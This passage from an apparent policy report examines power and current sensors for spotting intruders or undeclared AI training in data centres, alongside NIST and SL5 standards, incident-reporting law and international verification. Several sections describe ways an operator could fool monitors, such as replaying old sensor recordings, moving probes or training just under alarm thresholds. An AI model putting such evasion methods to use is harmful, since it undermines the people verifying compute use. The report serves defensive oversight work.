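But the ripple doesn't pass through transformers or between the three phases of a large supply, so the landlord needs a sensor for each phase of each power distribution unit. A building with 40 units would need 120 sensors. The method also requires alternating current, and it can't distinguish servers that share a power supply, as they do in some AI racks. It measures how much power a server draws but doesn't identify the workload.

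Tenants know their own servers but little about the building. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that landlords rarely say who else rents space and that short-term contractors often replace equipment. They worry that another tenant or a technician could plant a listening device or swap a component, although they cite no case of this happening. A power sensor would miss a hidden device with its own battery. The landlord's entry logs and camera recordings might reveal who planted it, but a tenant can't examine those without the landlord's help.

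Shah and Feldman estimate that colocation facilities make up more than 90 per cent of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity. Arrangements with landlords therefore matter at many sites, even though most computing takes place elsewhere.

### Following one alarm

Suppose a cloud company keeps its servers in a landlord's building and rents some of them to an AI developer. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a rack that should be idle starts to draw 90 kilowatts instead of 30.

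The landlord's meter records the rise in power. The cloud company has paid for 120 kilowatts, so the landlord's billing software raises no alarm, and the landlord has no job schedule to compare the reading with. Nothing more happens unless the contract requires the landlord to pass on its readings promptly.

If a meter shows that GPUs are in use, the cloud company's software compares the reading with its rental records and alerts an engineer. If the GPUs' own telemetry shows that they are idle, either the meter is wrong or the telemetry is false. The engineer can ask the meter's supplier about known faults and look for a third reading. Most servers have a management controller, a small separate processor that records power and temperature independently of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn that these controllers also have security flaws, so an intruder may have falsified that reading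 too. The engineer must also deal with many innocent faults, since hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly.

The controllers' readings match the meter's, so the engineer calls the developer, because only the developer can say whether the job is legitimate. An employee may simply have started a test without registering it. But the developer's security team may not answer until Monday, or may confirm that the job is theirs but refuse to describe it because it involves an unannounced model. The cloud company then has to take the developer's word or risk offending a large customer.

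Suppose the developer doesn't recognise the job. Disconnecting the rack from the network would disrupt little, because nobody was supposed to be using it. Copying the servers' memory as evidence is harder, since the memory may contain the developer's model parameters and the developer would have to agree. Cutting the power would stop the intruder but also erase the memory.

The most expensive decision is whether to pause the training of a large model on the neighbouring racks, which the intruder may also have reached. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates such decisions. If the training run uses 10,000 GPUs that rent for $3 an hour each, a six-hour pause costs $180,000. The developer may want to keep training until there is evidence that the intruder has spread, but investigators may have to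 pause the run to look for it.

By Monday evening, the investigators have found an unfamiliar program and the internet address it contacted, and the companies must decide whether to tell the government. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government. Intelligence agencies may be better placed to judge this, but they can't unless someone tells them about the breach.

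The companies also have to choose an agency to report to. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that the many government contact points cause confusion, and it recommends a single lead agency. That agency would probably have little use for the power readings, which only prompted the investigation. The program and the address are more valuable because analysts can compare them with other intrusions.

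The agency's findings may be classified, and the engineers who need them may lack security clearances. Mitch and colleagues suggest writing an unclassified summary or clearing some of the company's staff. Cleared staff can learn more but can't share it freely with their colleagues. The agency could also send an anonymised warning to other AI companies and ask each to report back, even if it finds nothing. The landlord's other tenants might benefit from the same warning, but no company or agency involved is clearly responsible for telling them.

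### What government and industry bring

Governments can offer threat intelligence, but companies don't always find it useful. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical details companies can get themselves and too few broad assessments that could guide executives' decisions. Such assessments could help an operator decide where to put its sensors. An operator that mainly fears altered hardware might test every new server on arrival, while one that fears malicious tenants might start with the machines it rents out.

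Government specialists could also try to defeat a monitoring system before a real attacker does. Agencies with their own large computing centres could provide test sites, as Mitch and colleagues propose for new hardware that protects model parameters. Researchers could test power sensors at these sites too, staging realistic intrusions without endangering a customer's work.

Standards bodies can bring together specialists who rarely work together. NIST (2026) scheduled speakers from the server manufacturer HPE and the SL5 group for the same session of a July workshop, covering construction, physical security and building control systems. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 security measures from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* with existing standards and found several that no standard covers in detail, which leaves gaps these bodies could fill.

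A government can also make monitoring a condition of its purchases, but this affects only companies that want its business, and very strict conditions may drive them away. A law could apply to every developer of high-risk models and give inspectors a right of entry, but Mitch and colleagues expect this to burden industry most. Neither approach has much effect on foreign data-centre landlords, and Shah and Feldman point out that most new data centres are being built outside the United States, where US regulators have no jurisdiction.

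Only industry has the machines, the workload records and the engineers who understand both. A signature check needs a recording of the declared work, which nobody can make without the operator's cooperation. An operator's engineer may know that a software update changed the current, while a government analyst with the same recording would have to guess. Mitch and colleagues warn that governments may lack the expertise to keep security rules up to date.

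Companies also have to divide the work among themselves. Google Cloud suggests that energy companies expand supply and strengthen their defences while Google provides monitoring tools and cybersecurity, which it sells. Cooperation with utilities may be slow. Bashir and colleagues describe utilities as planning ten or more years ahead and having to avoid mistakes, while the data centre industry plans five years ahead and accepts large risks.

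### When an inspector checks the operator

In the example above, the cloud company and the developer decide what an alarm means and whether to report it. An outside inspector can't leave those decisions to them, because they may be breaking the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, calls the party under inspection the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier.

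The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The first uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices that record the data passing between chips or measure physical effects such as power. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. A power sensor isn't enough for its layer, because somebody also has to confirm that the declared jobs really ran.

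The operator and the inspector both have to trust the sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest that they agree on one simple, published design. The operator would oversee manufacturing and physically limit what each device can transmit, while the inspector would rely on suppliers it trusts and on casings that reveal tampering. The chip maker's advice is less useful here than in operator-run monitoring. If the United States and China were checking each other, for example, each might distrust the other's chip makers.

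The parties would also share control of the computers that analyse the readings. The inspector would supply and run them, and the operator would guard the room and check how much information leaves it. This should prevent the operator from falsifying the results and the inspector from taking secrets, but each side would have to let the other's staff work beside its own.

An operator can still refuse to explain an alarm or open a server, and between companies that may end the investigation. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could instead treat refusal itself as a violation, and that inspectors could presume it hides a more serious one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors may also gain authority over the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that keeps chips switched off if inspectors can't verify them, and continuously checks that nobody has turned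 them back on. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors but only four include off-chip verification devices.

Employees become potential witnesses, so an operator that deceived the power sensors would also have to keep its staff quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. However, a small, carefully chosen team might be enough for a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect employees to become a weaker safeguard if AI systems take over more of the research.

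Intelligence agencies warn the operator about attackers when it runs the monitoring itself, but they would look for evidence against the operator if the monitoring were meant to check its compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Companies could become wary of sharing sensor data with their own government, since data that help to catch an intruder could later support a case against the company.

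The government's role depends on whether the rules are national or international. A national regulator checking a private company can order the landlord and the utility to hand over their records. Under an international agreement, the operator's own government may be helping it to cheat, so the inspector needs its own sensors, staff and computers.

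## Government standards, joint programmes and threat reporting

As of October 2026, no government agency appears to have a public programme with AI companies to test or run physical-layer monitoring in an AI data centre. Several groups are drafting voluntary security standards for these sites, and power companies already record data that could reveal a large training run. But most of the binding rules deal with reporting incidents or keeping the grid stable.

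### NIST's draft and the part still to come

America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document from July 2025, called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In response, NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026. The draft is a joint effort between NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

It divides a data centre's computing environment into four zones. One holds the accelerators, another holds the stored data, and a third handles requests from outside. The fourth manages the others, and most of the security monitoring takes place there. All the recommended monitoring uses software. It advises operators to log users' queries and the models' answers, track who opens which data and models, and look for unusual communication between programs.

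The draft doesn't recommend using power draw or emissions to detect intruders. It lists side-channel attacks and malicious use of power or heat only as threats to shared data centres. It mentions the power readings from servers' management controllers only when discussing how attackers could get in through those controllers.

The principle closest to physical-layer monitoring is Guo and Tomlinson's "verification-by-design". Under it, builders would plan for continuous monitoring from the start, so that users, operators and exporters could see whether a site was meeting its obligations. An off-chip power sensor could supply some of this evidence, although the draft doesn't suggest one.

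The separate project on power and cooling, which Guo and Tomlinson call "a correlative initiative", is under way and will also cover the building, the staff and the supply chain. It could specify where power meters should go and how fast they should sample. If neither document assigns someone to compare the readings with the job schedule, an operator could comply with both and still have meters that nobody uses for security.

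#### The July workshop

NIST planned an online workshop for 22 and 23 July, organised with the US military's supercomputing programme. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the topics included operational technology and power as well as computing. The agenda from NIST (2026) lists a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for AI data centre security standards, which may show how these areas will fit together. RAND was to present a standard for Security Level 3, two levels below the SL5 standard.

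Tomlinson was also due to chair a session on operational technology, construction and physical security. One of its four talks was about protecting the computers together with the mechanical and electrical systems, and another was about AI that manages cooling and energy use. No title on the agenda mentions detecting intruders from power or emissions. The smaller discussion groups also separated computing from facilities, so the specialists needed to design a power-monitoring system were split up.

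#### From voluntary guidance to contract terms

The public comment period for Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on 25 September. In late August, its publication history listed only the July version, and NIST would have had to work unusually fast to produce a revision by early October.

The final version of SP 800-239 will be voluntary for private companies, but it may become binding through contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* cites SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures. Federal contractors have to implement it under procurement rules and FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services that the government uses. If these also come to require SP 800-239, a recommendation to install power sensors could eventually become a condition of selling computing to the government.

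### The SL5 standard, RAND's design and the gap analysis

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is much stricter than NIST's draft, but it is also voluntary. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, so it keeps NIST's measures and adds tougher requirements to some of them. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026 and covers only measures that companies have to plan years in advance.

This is the current effort closest to a joint programme between industry and government. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and colocation providers. The acknowledgements list the security chiefs of OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Their contribution doesn't mean that they or their employers endorse every requirement.

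The standard calls for many kinds of monitoring. Sensors must cover every entrance to a protected zone, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. Operators must track how much data leaves the most protected part of the network, and accelerators must prove cryptographically which firmware they are running. The standard mentions power and radio emissions only as leaks to suppress.

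A later version of the overlay could add physical-layer monitoring without a new structure, by requiring off-chip sensors under SI-4, the existing SP 800-53 control for system monitoring. Sensors inside a shielded enclosure have to be planned before the enclosure is built, so they suit a standard about long-term planning.

Enforcement under the draft is weak for outside verification because a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a facility meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification may be good enough for a company looking for intruders, since it wants its sensors to work, but an inspector checking the operator couldn't rely on it.

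Some of the protections in the standard also depend on government cooperation. For example, NSA-certified network encryptors are normally available only to the government and its contractors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the group's expected outcomes, which include lasting collaboration between the government and AI companies and proposals for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA. Physical-layer monitoring would suit such a partnership, since DARPA has already run a programme on small devices. These outcomes are still aims rather than existing programmes.

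#### A design based on prevention

RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres aims at the same security level. It divides the system into isolated parts and connects them through data diodes, links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. For the most critical components, engineers use formal methods, or mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified. RAND believes such a site can be built with proven technology and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

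Power sensors, which RAND's summary doesn't mention, would complement the design. A proof that a circuit's design is correct can't show that the factory built the circuit as designed or that nobody has altered it since. A sensor might detect if the finished hardware started to behave differently. It could send its alarms out through a data diode, so that an outside attacker would have no way to reach the sensor.

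#### Where ordinary security tools fall short

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of sites that train the most advanced models. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training. Many of their measures still apply, but companies have to improvise the rest.

One of the gaps is a good reason to use physical sensors. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a company's network. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators, often too fast for these tools, and the connections between accelerators have no inspection points. A current probe doesn't need to handle this traffic, so it can monitor a GPU without slowing the GPU down. The probe gives much less information than inspecting the data would, but inspecting the data may not be possible.

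The foundation's summary doesn't draw this conclusion. It describes emanations as a leak that data-centre standards seldom control well enough outside classified sites. The analysis also assumes that one company owns and uses the whole site, so it doesn't address how landlords, cloud companies and tenants would share an alarm.

### Using grid data for security

Power companies have their own reasons to measure AI data centres, whose fluctuating loads can disturb the grid. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power industry. They become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

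IFP, an American think tank, notes that NERC's reliability guideline is voluntary. Before a FERC decision expected in June 2026, it proposed letting customers with large loads connect to the grid sooner if they agreed to reduce their consumption when asked and accepted binding security controls. NERC would then write cyber and physical security standards for "Computational Load Entities", its term for such customers. Connection delays are costly, so operators might well accept a fast power meter in return for an earlier connection. However, IFP's interim controls would apply to the systems that face the grid, so an operator could meet them without monitoring any GPUs.

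The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a data-centre institute, and the department has worked on grid sensors that record the oscillations data centres cause. This work is meant to help the grid cope with data centres, but some of the same engineers could also study intruders. The agenda for NIST's workshop included an Oak Ridge talk on securing AI services on supercomputers.

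An earlier project at Idaho National Laboratory, which also belongs to the department, is a possible model. *CyOTE Asset Owner Engagement Side Channel Power Analysis Prototype* (Durller, Costanza and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype from a programme in which the department works with energy companies to detect attacks on operational technology. An "asset owner" is a company that owns such equipment. The prototype was apparently meant for industrial control equipment, not AI data centres, but AI operators could copy the arrangement, with a national laboratory developing the detector and a company providing realistic test conditions.

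#### What the recorders can show

Whether grid data can help with security depends first on how often the instruments take readings. NERC's binding standard PRC-002 sets minimum sampling rates for two kinds of recorder at selected points on the transmission grid. The table compares these recorders with slower instruments.

| Instrument | Rate | What it could show of a training run |
|---|---|---|
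| Billing meter | Typically one reading every 15 to 60 minutes | The start and end of a very large run |
| Utility's control system | About one reading a second, often fewer | Longer pauses; most one-second cycles are lost |
| Disturbance recorder | At least 30 readings a second, continuously | The rhythm of the training steps |
| Fault recorder | At least 960 readings a second, for about half a second after a fault | Faster fluctuations, but usually less than one training step |

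The disturbance recorder is the most promising. It takes at least 30 readings a second, and Kimpson and colleagues' simulated detector needed only two. The fault recorder is fast enough to follow oscillations up to 480 hertz, but it starts recording only when something goes wrong on the grid and may stop before one training step is over.

Location is a bigger limitation than speed. The standard requires recorders at points that matter for grid stability, which may be far from any data centre. If a recorder measures a line that supplies several customers, an analyst would have to work out which one was causing an oscillation.

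PRC-002 also requires power companies to keep the recordings retrievable for only ten days, whereas an intruder may go unnoticed for months. Anyone who wanted to use the recordings for security would have to analyse them continuously or pay for longer storage. The standard requires companies to supply recordings to grid operators and reliability bodies that request them, but it gives security agencies no such right.

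Even better access to grid data would rarely reveal an intruder. A cryptocurrency miner that uses a whole 100-kilowatt rack changes the consumption of a one-gigawatt site by only 0.01 per cent. An attempt to disturb the grid with thousands of GPUs would be easier to see. The data would be most useful to outside inspectors who want to verify whether a declared inference site is running a large training job.

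### Reporting an incident in the United States

An American company can voluntarily report a breach to the government, but whether it must depends on its business, its customers and the consequences of the breach. IAPS writes that most AI companies have no duty to report, although some narrower rules apply.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
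| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Companies in critical sectors that the final rule covers | Substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours | The duty starts only when the final rule takes effect |
| Stock-market disclosure rule | Companies listed in the United States | Incidents that matter to investors | Four business days after the company decides that the incident matters | In force |
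| Defence contract rule | Contractors that hold certain defence information | Incidents affecting that information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours | In force |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the most heavily trained models | Critical safety incidents | Usually 15 days | In force since January 2026 |

A serious theft could go unreported under the rules. Under California's law, theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The stock-market rule doesn't cover privately owned companies, and it requires only a public statement for investors, who need much less technical detail than other security teams do.

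IAPS describes the final rule under the 2022 act as forthcoming and wants the Department of Homeland Security to make sure that it covers the relevant AI data centres. Coverage depends partly on what counts as critical infrastructure, which US law defines as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. ARI (2026), a report by an advocacy group, discusses whether AI meets this definition and whether it forms a coherent sector that would benefit from better coordination. Each recognised sector has a lead federal agency, so a separate AI sector would also give companies a clear place to report.

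A newer voluntary channel may also exist. According to a summary by the security vendor Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 creates a clearinghouse where federal agencies and companies can exchange information about AI-related cyber threats. The summary doesn't mention readings from physical sensors, but the clearinghouse could still accept them if companies trusted it and its analysts could interpret them.

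#### Why near misses matter

All four rules in the table require a company to report only after it has established that something serious happened. An unexplained power reading wouldn't meet that standard. Even if the company investigated and removed an intruder before any harm occurred, it might not have to report anything.

IAPS therefore proposes that AI companies and governments share information about near misses as well as incidents. Governments would understand the threat better and could give companies declassified intelligence in return. If the 2022 act doesn't cover AI data centres, IAPS suggests a voluntary arrangement, with reporting duties written into federal contracts.

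Physical-layer monitoring would benefit from shared threat reports more than most methods would, because a single alarm is hard to interpret. Suppose idle servers at one company start drawing short bursts of power at night. The engineers find no intruder and blame a software fault. If two other companies report the same bursts on the same model of server, the manufacturer has good reason to examine the firmware. It may find a harmless update or a malicious one, and either answer would help all three companies.

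For a first comparison, a report would probably only need to give the server model, the firmware version, the time and size of the change in power, and any explanation the company found. It wouldn't need to include the raw recording, which may contain secrets. Companies would also have to describe events in the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation found no common vocabulary for incidents such as the theft of model parameters or the sabotage of a training run, and recommends developing one. Unexplained physical signals would need their own category, because at first nobody knows whether they are attacks.

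IAPS also expects reporting to encourage better security, since companies want to protect their reputations. This aim conflicts with the sharing of near misses, because a company that fears embarrassment has a reason to report as few as possible. American aviation deals with a similar problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports from pilots and other staff. An AI scheme might likewise work better if the body collecting the reports couldn't punish the companies.

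### The European Union

The EU already has binding cybersecurity rules for many data centres. Its NIS2 directive of 2022, which member states implement through their own laws, covers most cloud and data-centre companies except the smallest. They must manage their security risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. They must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the incident, and a final report within a month of that notification.

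The directive also lets companies report near misses voluntarily, so Europe already has a legal basis for part of what IAPS proposes. But the directive doesn't prescribe power or emission sensors, and its definition of data-centre services excludes facilities that a company runs only for its own purposes. A developer that trains models at its own site may therefore have no duties as a data-centre provider, though it could have some because of its other services.

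The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A regulator could accept physical-layer monitoring as part of adequate protection, but the act doesn't require it.

A separate EU rule requires data centres to report their energy use once a year if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough power for about 500 H100 GPUs, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Inspectors can't use an annual total to distinguish training from inference, but the reports could help them compile a list of known sites.

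The list would be much less useful against a government that was hiding something, because operators supply the figures themselves and the rule exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. A secret state project could easily fall under that exemption.

### The United Kingdom

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators more government support in an emergency but doesn't by itself impose security duties. As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add such duties for data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts for sites that a company runs only for its own use. The bill would therefore cover large private training sites that fall outside NIS2's definition. Operators would have to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24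 hours and a full notification within 72.

Neither the designation nor the bill calls for physical-layer monitoring. British regulators often use the Cyber Assessment Framework from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It describes the results an organisation should achieve and lets it choose the tools. The NIST workshop included a University of Bristol talk on applying this framework to an AI supercomputer. Under such a framework, an operator could use power sensors to help show that it can detect intruders, but it would have to convince the assessor that the sensors work.

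## Running the sensors at scale

To satisfy such an assessor, an operator would have to keep its sensors working across a whole site for years. The researchers who recorded GPU supply current worked with one GPU at a time. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, things that hardly matter in a laboratory, such as the size of a recording or an occasional false alarm, can make the system unusable.

### Too much data

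A probe that takes 10 million 16-bit readings a second produces 20 megabytes of data a second. A site with one probe on each of 100,000 GPUs would produce 2 terabytes a second.

| Output | From one sensor | From the whole site | Whole site in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe on each GPU, 10 million readings a second | 20 megabytes a second | 2 terabytes a second | 173 petabytes |
| Current probe on each GPU, 200,000 readings a second | 400 kilobytes a second | 40 gigabytes a second | 3.5 petabytes |
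| 25 features calculated each second, four bytes each | 100 bytes a second | 10 megabytes a second | 864 gigabytes |
| One building meter, 20 readings a second | 40 bytes a second | 40 bytes a second | 3.5 megabytes |

The slower probe loses little information. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson calculated many of his features from the signal's strength over time, which the slower probe measured to within 0.3 per cent of the result at ten times the sampling rate.

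Even so, 40 gigabytes a second is too much to send across a site for analysis. Each sensor could instead calculate the features itself and send only those. A day of stored readings at the slower rate would take up 35 gigabytes per sensor, about as much as a cheap memory card holds.

The server's own processors are poorly suited to this work, even when the operator trusts them. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia built a program that read each GPU's activity every millisecond, which is far slower than a current probe. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program used a considerable number of processor cores.

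### Too many alarms

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs, each with its own monitor, would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. If an analyst needed ten minutes to review each alarm, the site would need about 1,900 analysts on duty at all times.

This number illustrates the problem but doesn't predict the number of false alarms at a real site, because a single alarm is very weak evidence of a rate. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 an hour across the site. The GPU was also idle when the alarm occurred, and the evidence about busy GPUs is even weaker.

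False alarms at a real site wouldn't be independent either. A software update might set off every monitor in a building within a minute, which would give the security team thousands of alarms but only one event to investigate.

**Grouping.** The operator could require two GPUs in the same server to be in alarm at once. Suppose each server has eight GPUs, each false alarm lasts ten seconds and the alarms are independent. The rate of overlapping alarms in one server is then

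8 × 7 × λ² × d

where λ is the number of false alarms per GPU per hour and d is the length of an alarm in hours. With Kimpson's rate, the whole site would have about 25 overlaps an hour instead of 11,400 alarms. The rule would miss a cryptocurrency miner on a single GPU, but this matters less to an inspector looking for a large training run, which normally uses every GPU in a server.

**Persistence.** Kimpson's monitor already ignores isolated flagged windows. A large training run lasts for days, so an inspector could also wait until a GPU has spent more than, say, 5 per cent of an hour in alarm. In Kimpson's test, an idle GPU probably spent no more than 0.1 per cent of the time in alarm. An operator who knew the rule could train on every GPU for just under three minutes an hour, which across the site would equal 5,000 GPUs training continuously. The inspector should therefore also add up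 alarm time across all GPUs, because a total far above the usual level would reveal this kind of evasion.

**Job schedules.** If 10,000 GPUs trigger alarms and all belong to one job, the security team can treat the alarms as one case and call one engineer. Meta already combines power readings with job records to decide which GPUs should use less power. Ardestani and colleagues describe the program, Dimmer, which looks up the size of each job before deciding. An outside inspector can use the job schedule to sort alarms but not to dismiss them, because the operator wrote the schedule.

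An operator might accept ten false alarms a day across a site with 100,000 GPUs. Each GPU could then cause a false alarm only once every 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years. No published detector has come close to demonstrating a rate that low.

### Work and equipment that keep changing

Normal operations can make the reference recordings for a signature check obsolete. Meta's engineers planned for a limit of 960 watts per GPU, then raised it to 1,020 watts after measuring the installed racks. Dimmer lowers the power of all the GPUs supplied by a piece of electrical equipment when that equipment nears 97 per cent of its limit, so a GPU's current can change because other GPUs on the same equipment are busy. Kimpson tested changed power limits only during training. Nobody knows how often declared work would set off an alarm under a new limit.

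The signal can also change without an obvious cause. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1 per cent of the windows from an idle GPU on one day and 9 per cent on the next. Token generation was much steadier, and the monitor flagged only five of 850 windows over several days. Each of the five was the first window of its run, so the monitor could probably ignore the first few seconds after a declared start.

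The remedy is to record each workload on several days and under every power limit in use. Twenty workloads, three power limits and three days make 180 recordings. Kimpson's recordings usually lasted about a quarter of an hour, so 180 would take roughly 43 hours on one GPU. This is easy if a single set works for every GPU of the same model, which nobody has tested. If each GPU needs its own set, the site must spend almost two days making recordings. The GPUs could do useful declared work during that time, but if outsiders are verifying the site, an inspector would have to witness all the recording. A new generation of chips would require a new set.

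#### Several GPUs on one supply

The published tests used an H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own power cable. In large racks such as Nvidia's GB200, a metal rail called a busbar carries the current to trays that each hold several GPUs, so there may be no accessible cable that supplies only a single GPU.

A probe at the tray would measure the GPUs' combined current. If a site runs 20 workloads and each of eight GPUs can run any of them, there are 2.2 million possible combinations, far too many to record. GPUs in a server often work on the same job, which leaves many fewer combinations. The operator could require this on monitored servers, or ask the manufacturer to build a sensor into each GPU's power circuit. A built-in sensor would suit an operator that trusts the manufacturer, but an inspector might want to examine it first.

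### Smoothing that protects the grid and hides the signal

Power companies want data centres to remove the power fluctuations that would allow training to be detected with a building meter. Choukse and colleagues found that the power swings of a large training job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz. Swings at these frequencies can make long transmission lines and power-station equipment resonate, which may damage turbines.

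One example of a utility's rules limits how much of a data centre's power fluctuation can fall between 0.1 and 20 hertz. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also describes connection requirements that limit the size of oscillations at particular frequencies. More data centres are therefore likely to smooth their power draw.

| Method | Reported cost | Effect at the building meter | Likely effect at the GPU's cable |
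|---|---|---|---|
| A program gives the GPU pointless calculations during pauses | Less than 3 to 5 per cent of training speed, and wasted energy | Swings shrink or seem to vanish | Signal changes |
| The GPU's firmware keeps its power above a set floor | 10.5 per cent more energy in one simulation | Smaller swings remain | Signal changes |
| Capacitors in the rack's power supply absorb short changes | Extra hardware | Changes of up to 60 milliseconds fade; the one-second cycle remains | Signal survives |
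| A battery and filter in the rack absorb longer changes | Less than 1.25 per cent of the rack's price, estimated from a prototype | The one-second cycle falls to about 1.6 per cent of its size | Signal survives |

#### Smoothing on the GPU

Nvidia's GB200 has built-in power smoothing. Nvidia lists settings for how fast power may rise or fall, the minimum power level, and how long the GPU holds that level after work stops. According to Choukse and colleagues, the minimum can be set no higher than 90 per cent of the GPU's rated power, while short peaks can reach 110 per cent. That range, 20 per cent of rated power, is too wide for a utility that lets a 100-megawatt job vary by only 10 megawatts. Choukse and colleagues therefore suggest adding filler calculations or batteries where the rules are strict.

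Meta tried filler calculations on a very large training cluster. Its program adds as much as about 800 watts of load per GPU and backs off when it would slow the training. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program completely removed the power pulses caused by training.

Statistical methods can detect a pulse that is no longer visible on a graph. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who raised power during the pauses, and their tracker detected every run at every setting. Nobody has tested the tracker on measurements from a cluster with real smoothing, so it is unclear whether the pulse's disappearance from the graph or its detection in simulation matters more.

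Filler calculations and power floors also affect the readings from a probe on the GPU's own cable, because they change how much power the GPU draws. For example, smoothing may fill in the brief dip in power during an optimizer update. The published tests of current probes don't cover GPUs with smoothing switched on. An operator would at least have to make its reference recordings with the smoothing settings it uses every day.

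#### Smoothing with batteries

A battery leaves the signal at the GPU's own cable intact. *EasyRider* describes a prototype rack battery that limits how fast the power drawn from the grid can change. The share of an oscillation that remains on the grid side is

β / √(β² + (2πf)²)

where f is the frequency and β is the allowed rate of change. The prototype's β is 0.1, meaning 10 per cent of rated power per second. At 1 hertz, only 1.6 per cent of the swing remains, so a 30-megawatt swing would shrink to about half a megawatt.

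This may not be enough to hide the training rhythm from a building meter. The tracker looks for a frequency that stands out from the others, and the battery weakens the fluctuations of inference by a similar factor, so the meter's own noise becomes the main limit. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the random background in a training signal had about 1,000 times the power of the meter's noise. The battery would cut the power of a 1-hertz oscillation by a factor of about 4,000. If the training rhythm had 20 times the power of the background before smoothing, it would still have about five times the power of the meter's noise afterwards. This estimate is rough because the noise level in the simulations was only an example. A larger battery could erase the rhythm completely.

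Smoothing power draw may also lead operators to install better sensors. A battery can compensate for a change in power only if something measures the change first, and *EasyRider* uses fast sensors in the rack for this. Choukse and colleagues also want a backup system that continuously analyses power fluctuations across the site and intervenes when it detects a dangerous frequency. A security team could use the same readings to look for undeclared training. An outside inspector would need access to those readings or a separate meter.

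### Fitting, checking and protecting the sensors

To fit a coil around a cable, a technician has to reach inside a rack of expensive, working equipment. A slip with a metal tool could cause a short circuit carrying hundreds of amperes. Ardestani and colleagues considered even their oscilloscope checks too intrusive to carry out across the whole site.

If each probe took ten minutes to install, 100 technicians would need about a month to install 100,000. An operator could spread the work over time by fitting probes whenever servers were already off for repair. New racks could arrive with the probes installed, which would be quicker and safer, but someone would have to guard against tampering at the factory.

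#### Calibration

Kimpson's detector would still work if a probe read slightly too high, but it might not if a loose coil picked up current from a neighbouring cable. A thin extra wire through each coil could carry a known test current, and a wrong reading would show that the coil had moved or failed.

Power meters can be checked against one another. The panels in Meta's data centre can each supply up to 197.5 kilowatts to a group of racks. If the rack meters add up to 150 kilowatts but the panel's meter reads 170, then a meter is wrong or something is drawing power without its own meter. This method can't find very small loads, because a 2 per cent error at a fully loaded panel is about four kilowatts, enough to run four GPUs.

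#### Tampering

Someone who wants to defeat a sensor could remove it, move it to another cable or replace its readings with an old recording. Removal is easy to notice because the signal disappears, but the other two methods may produce normal-looking data. To check for them, the security team can start a short, known job at a random time and see whether the right sensor responds within seconds, a response that an old recording would not contain.

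A seal shows whether anybody has opened the sensor, and a digital signature shows whether anybody has changed a reading since the sensor produced it. Neither can show that the sensor's coil is around the wrong cable, so an inspector would also have to examine the wiring and look for a second supply that bypasses the sensor.

#### Sensors as a way in

Each sensor in a network of a hundred thousand is also a small computer that an intruder might attack. The sensors would probably all run the same software, so one flaw could expose them all. An intruder could use them to reach other systems, spy on the GPUs or flood the security team with false alarms.

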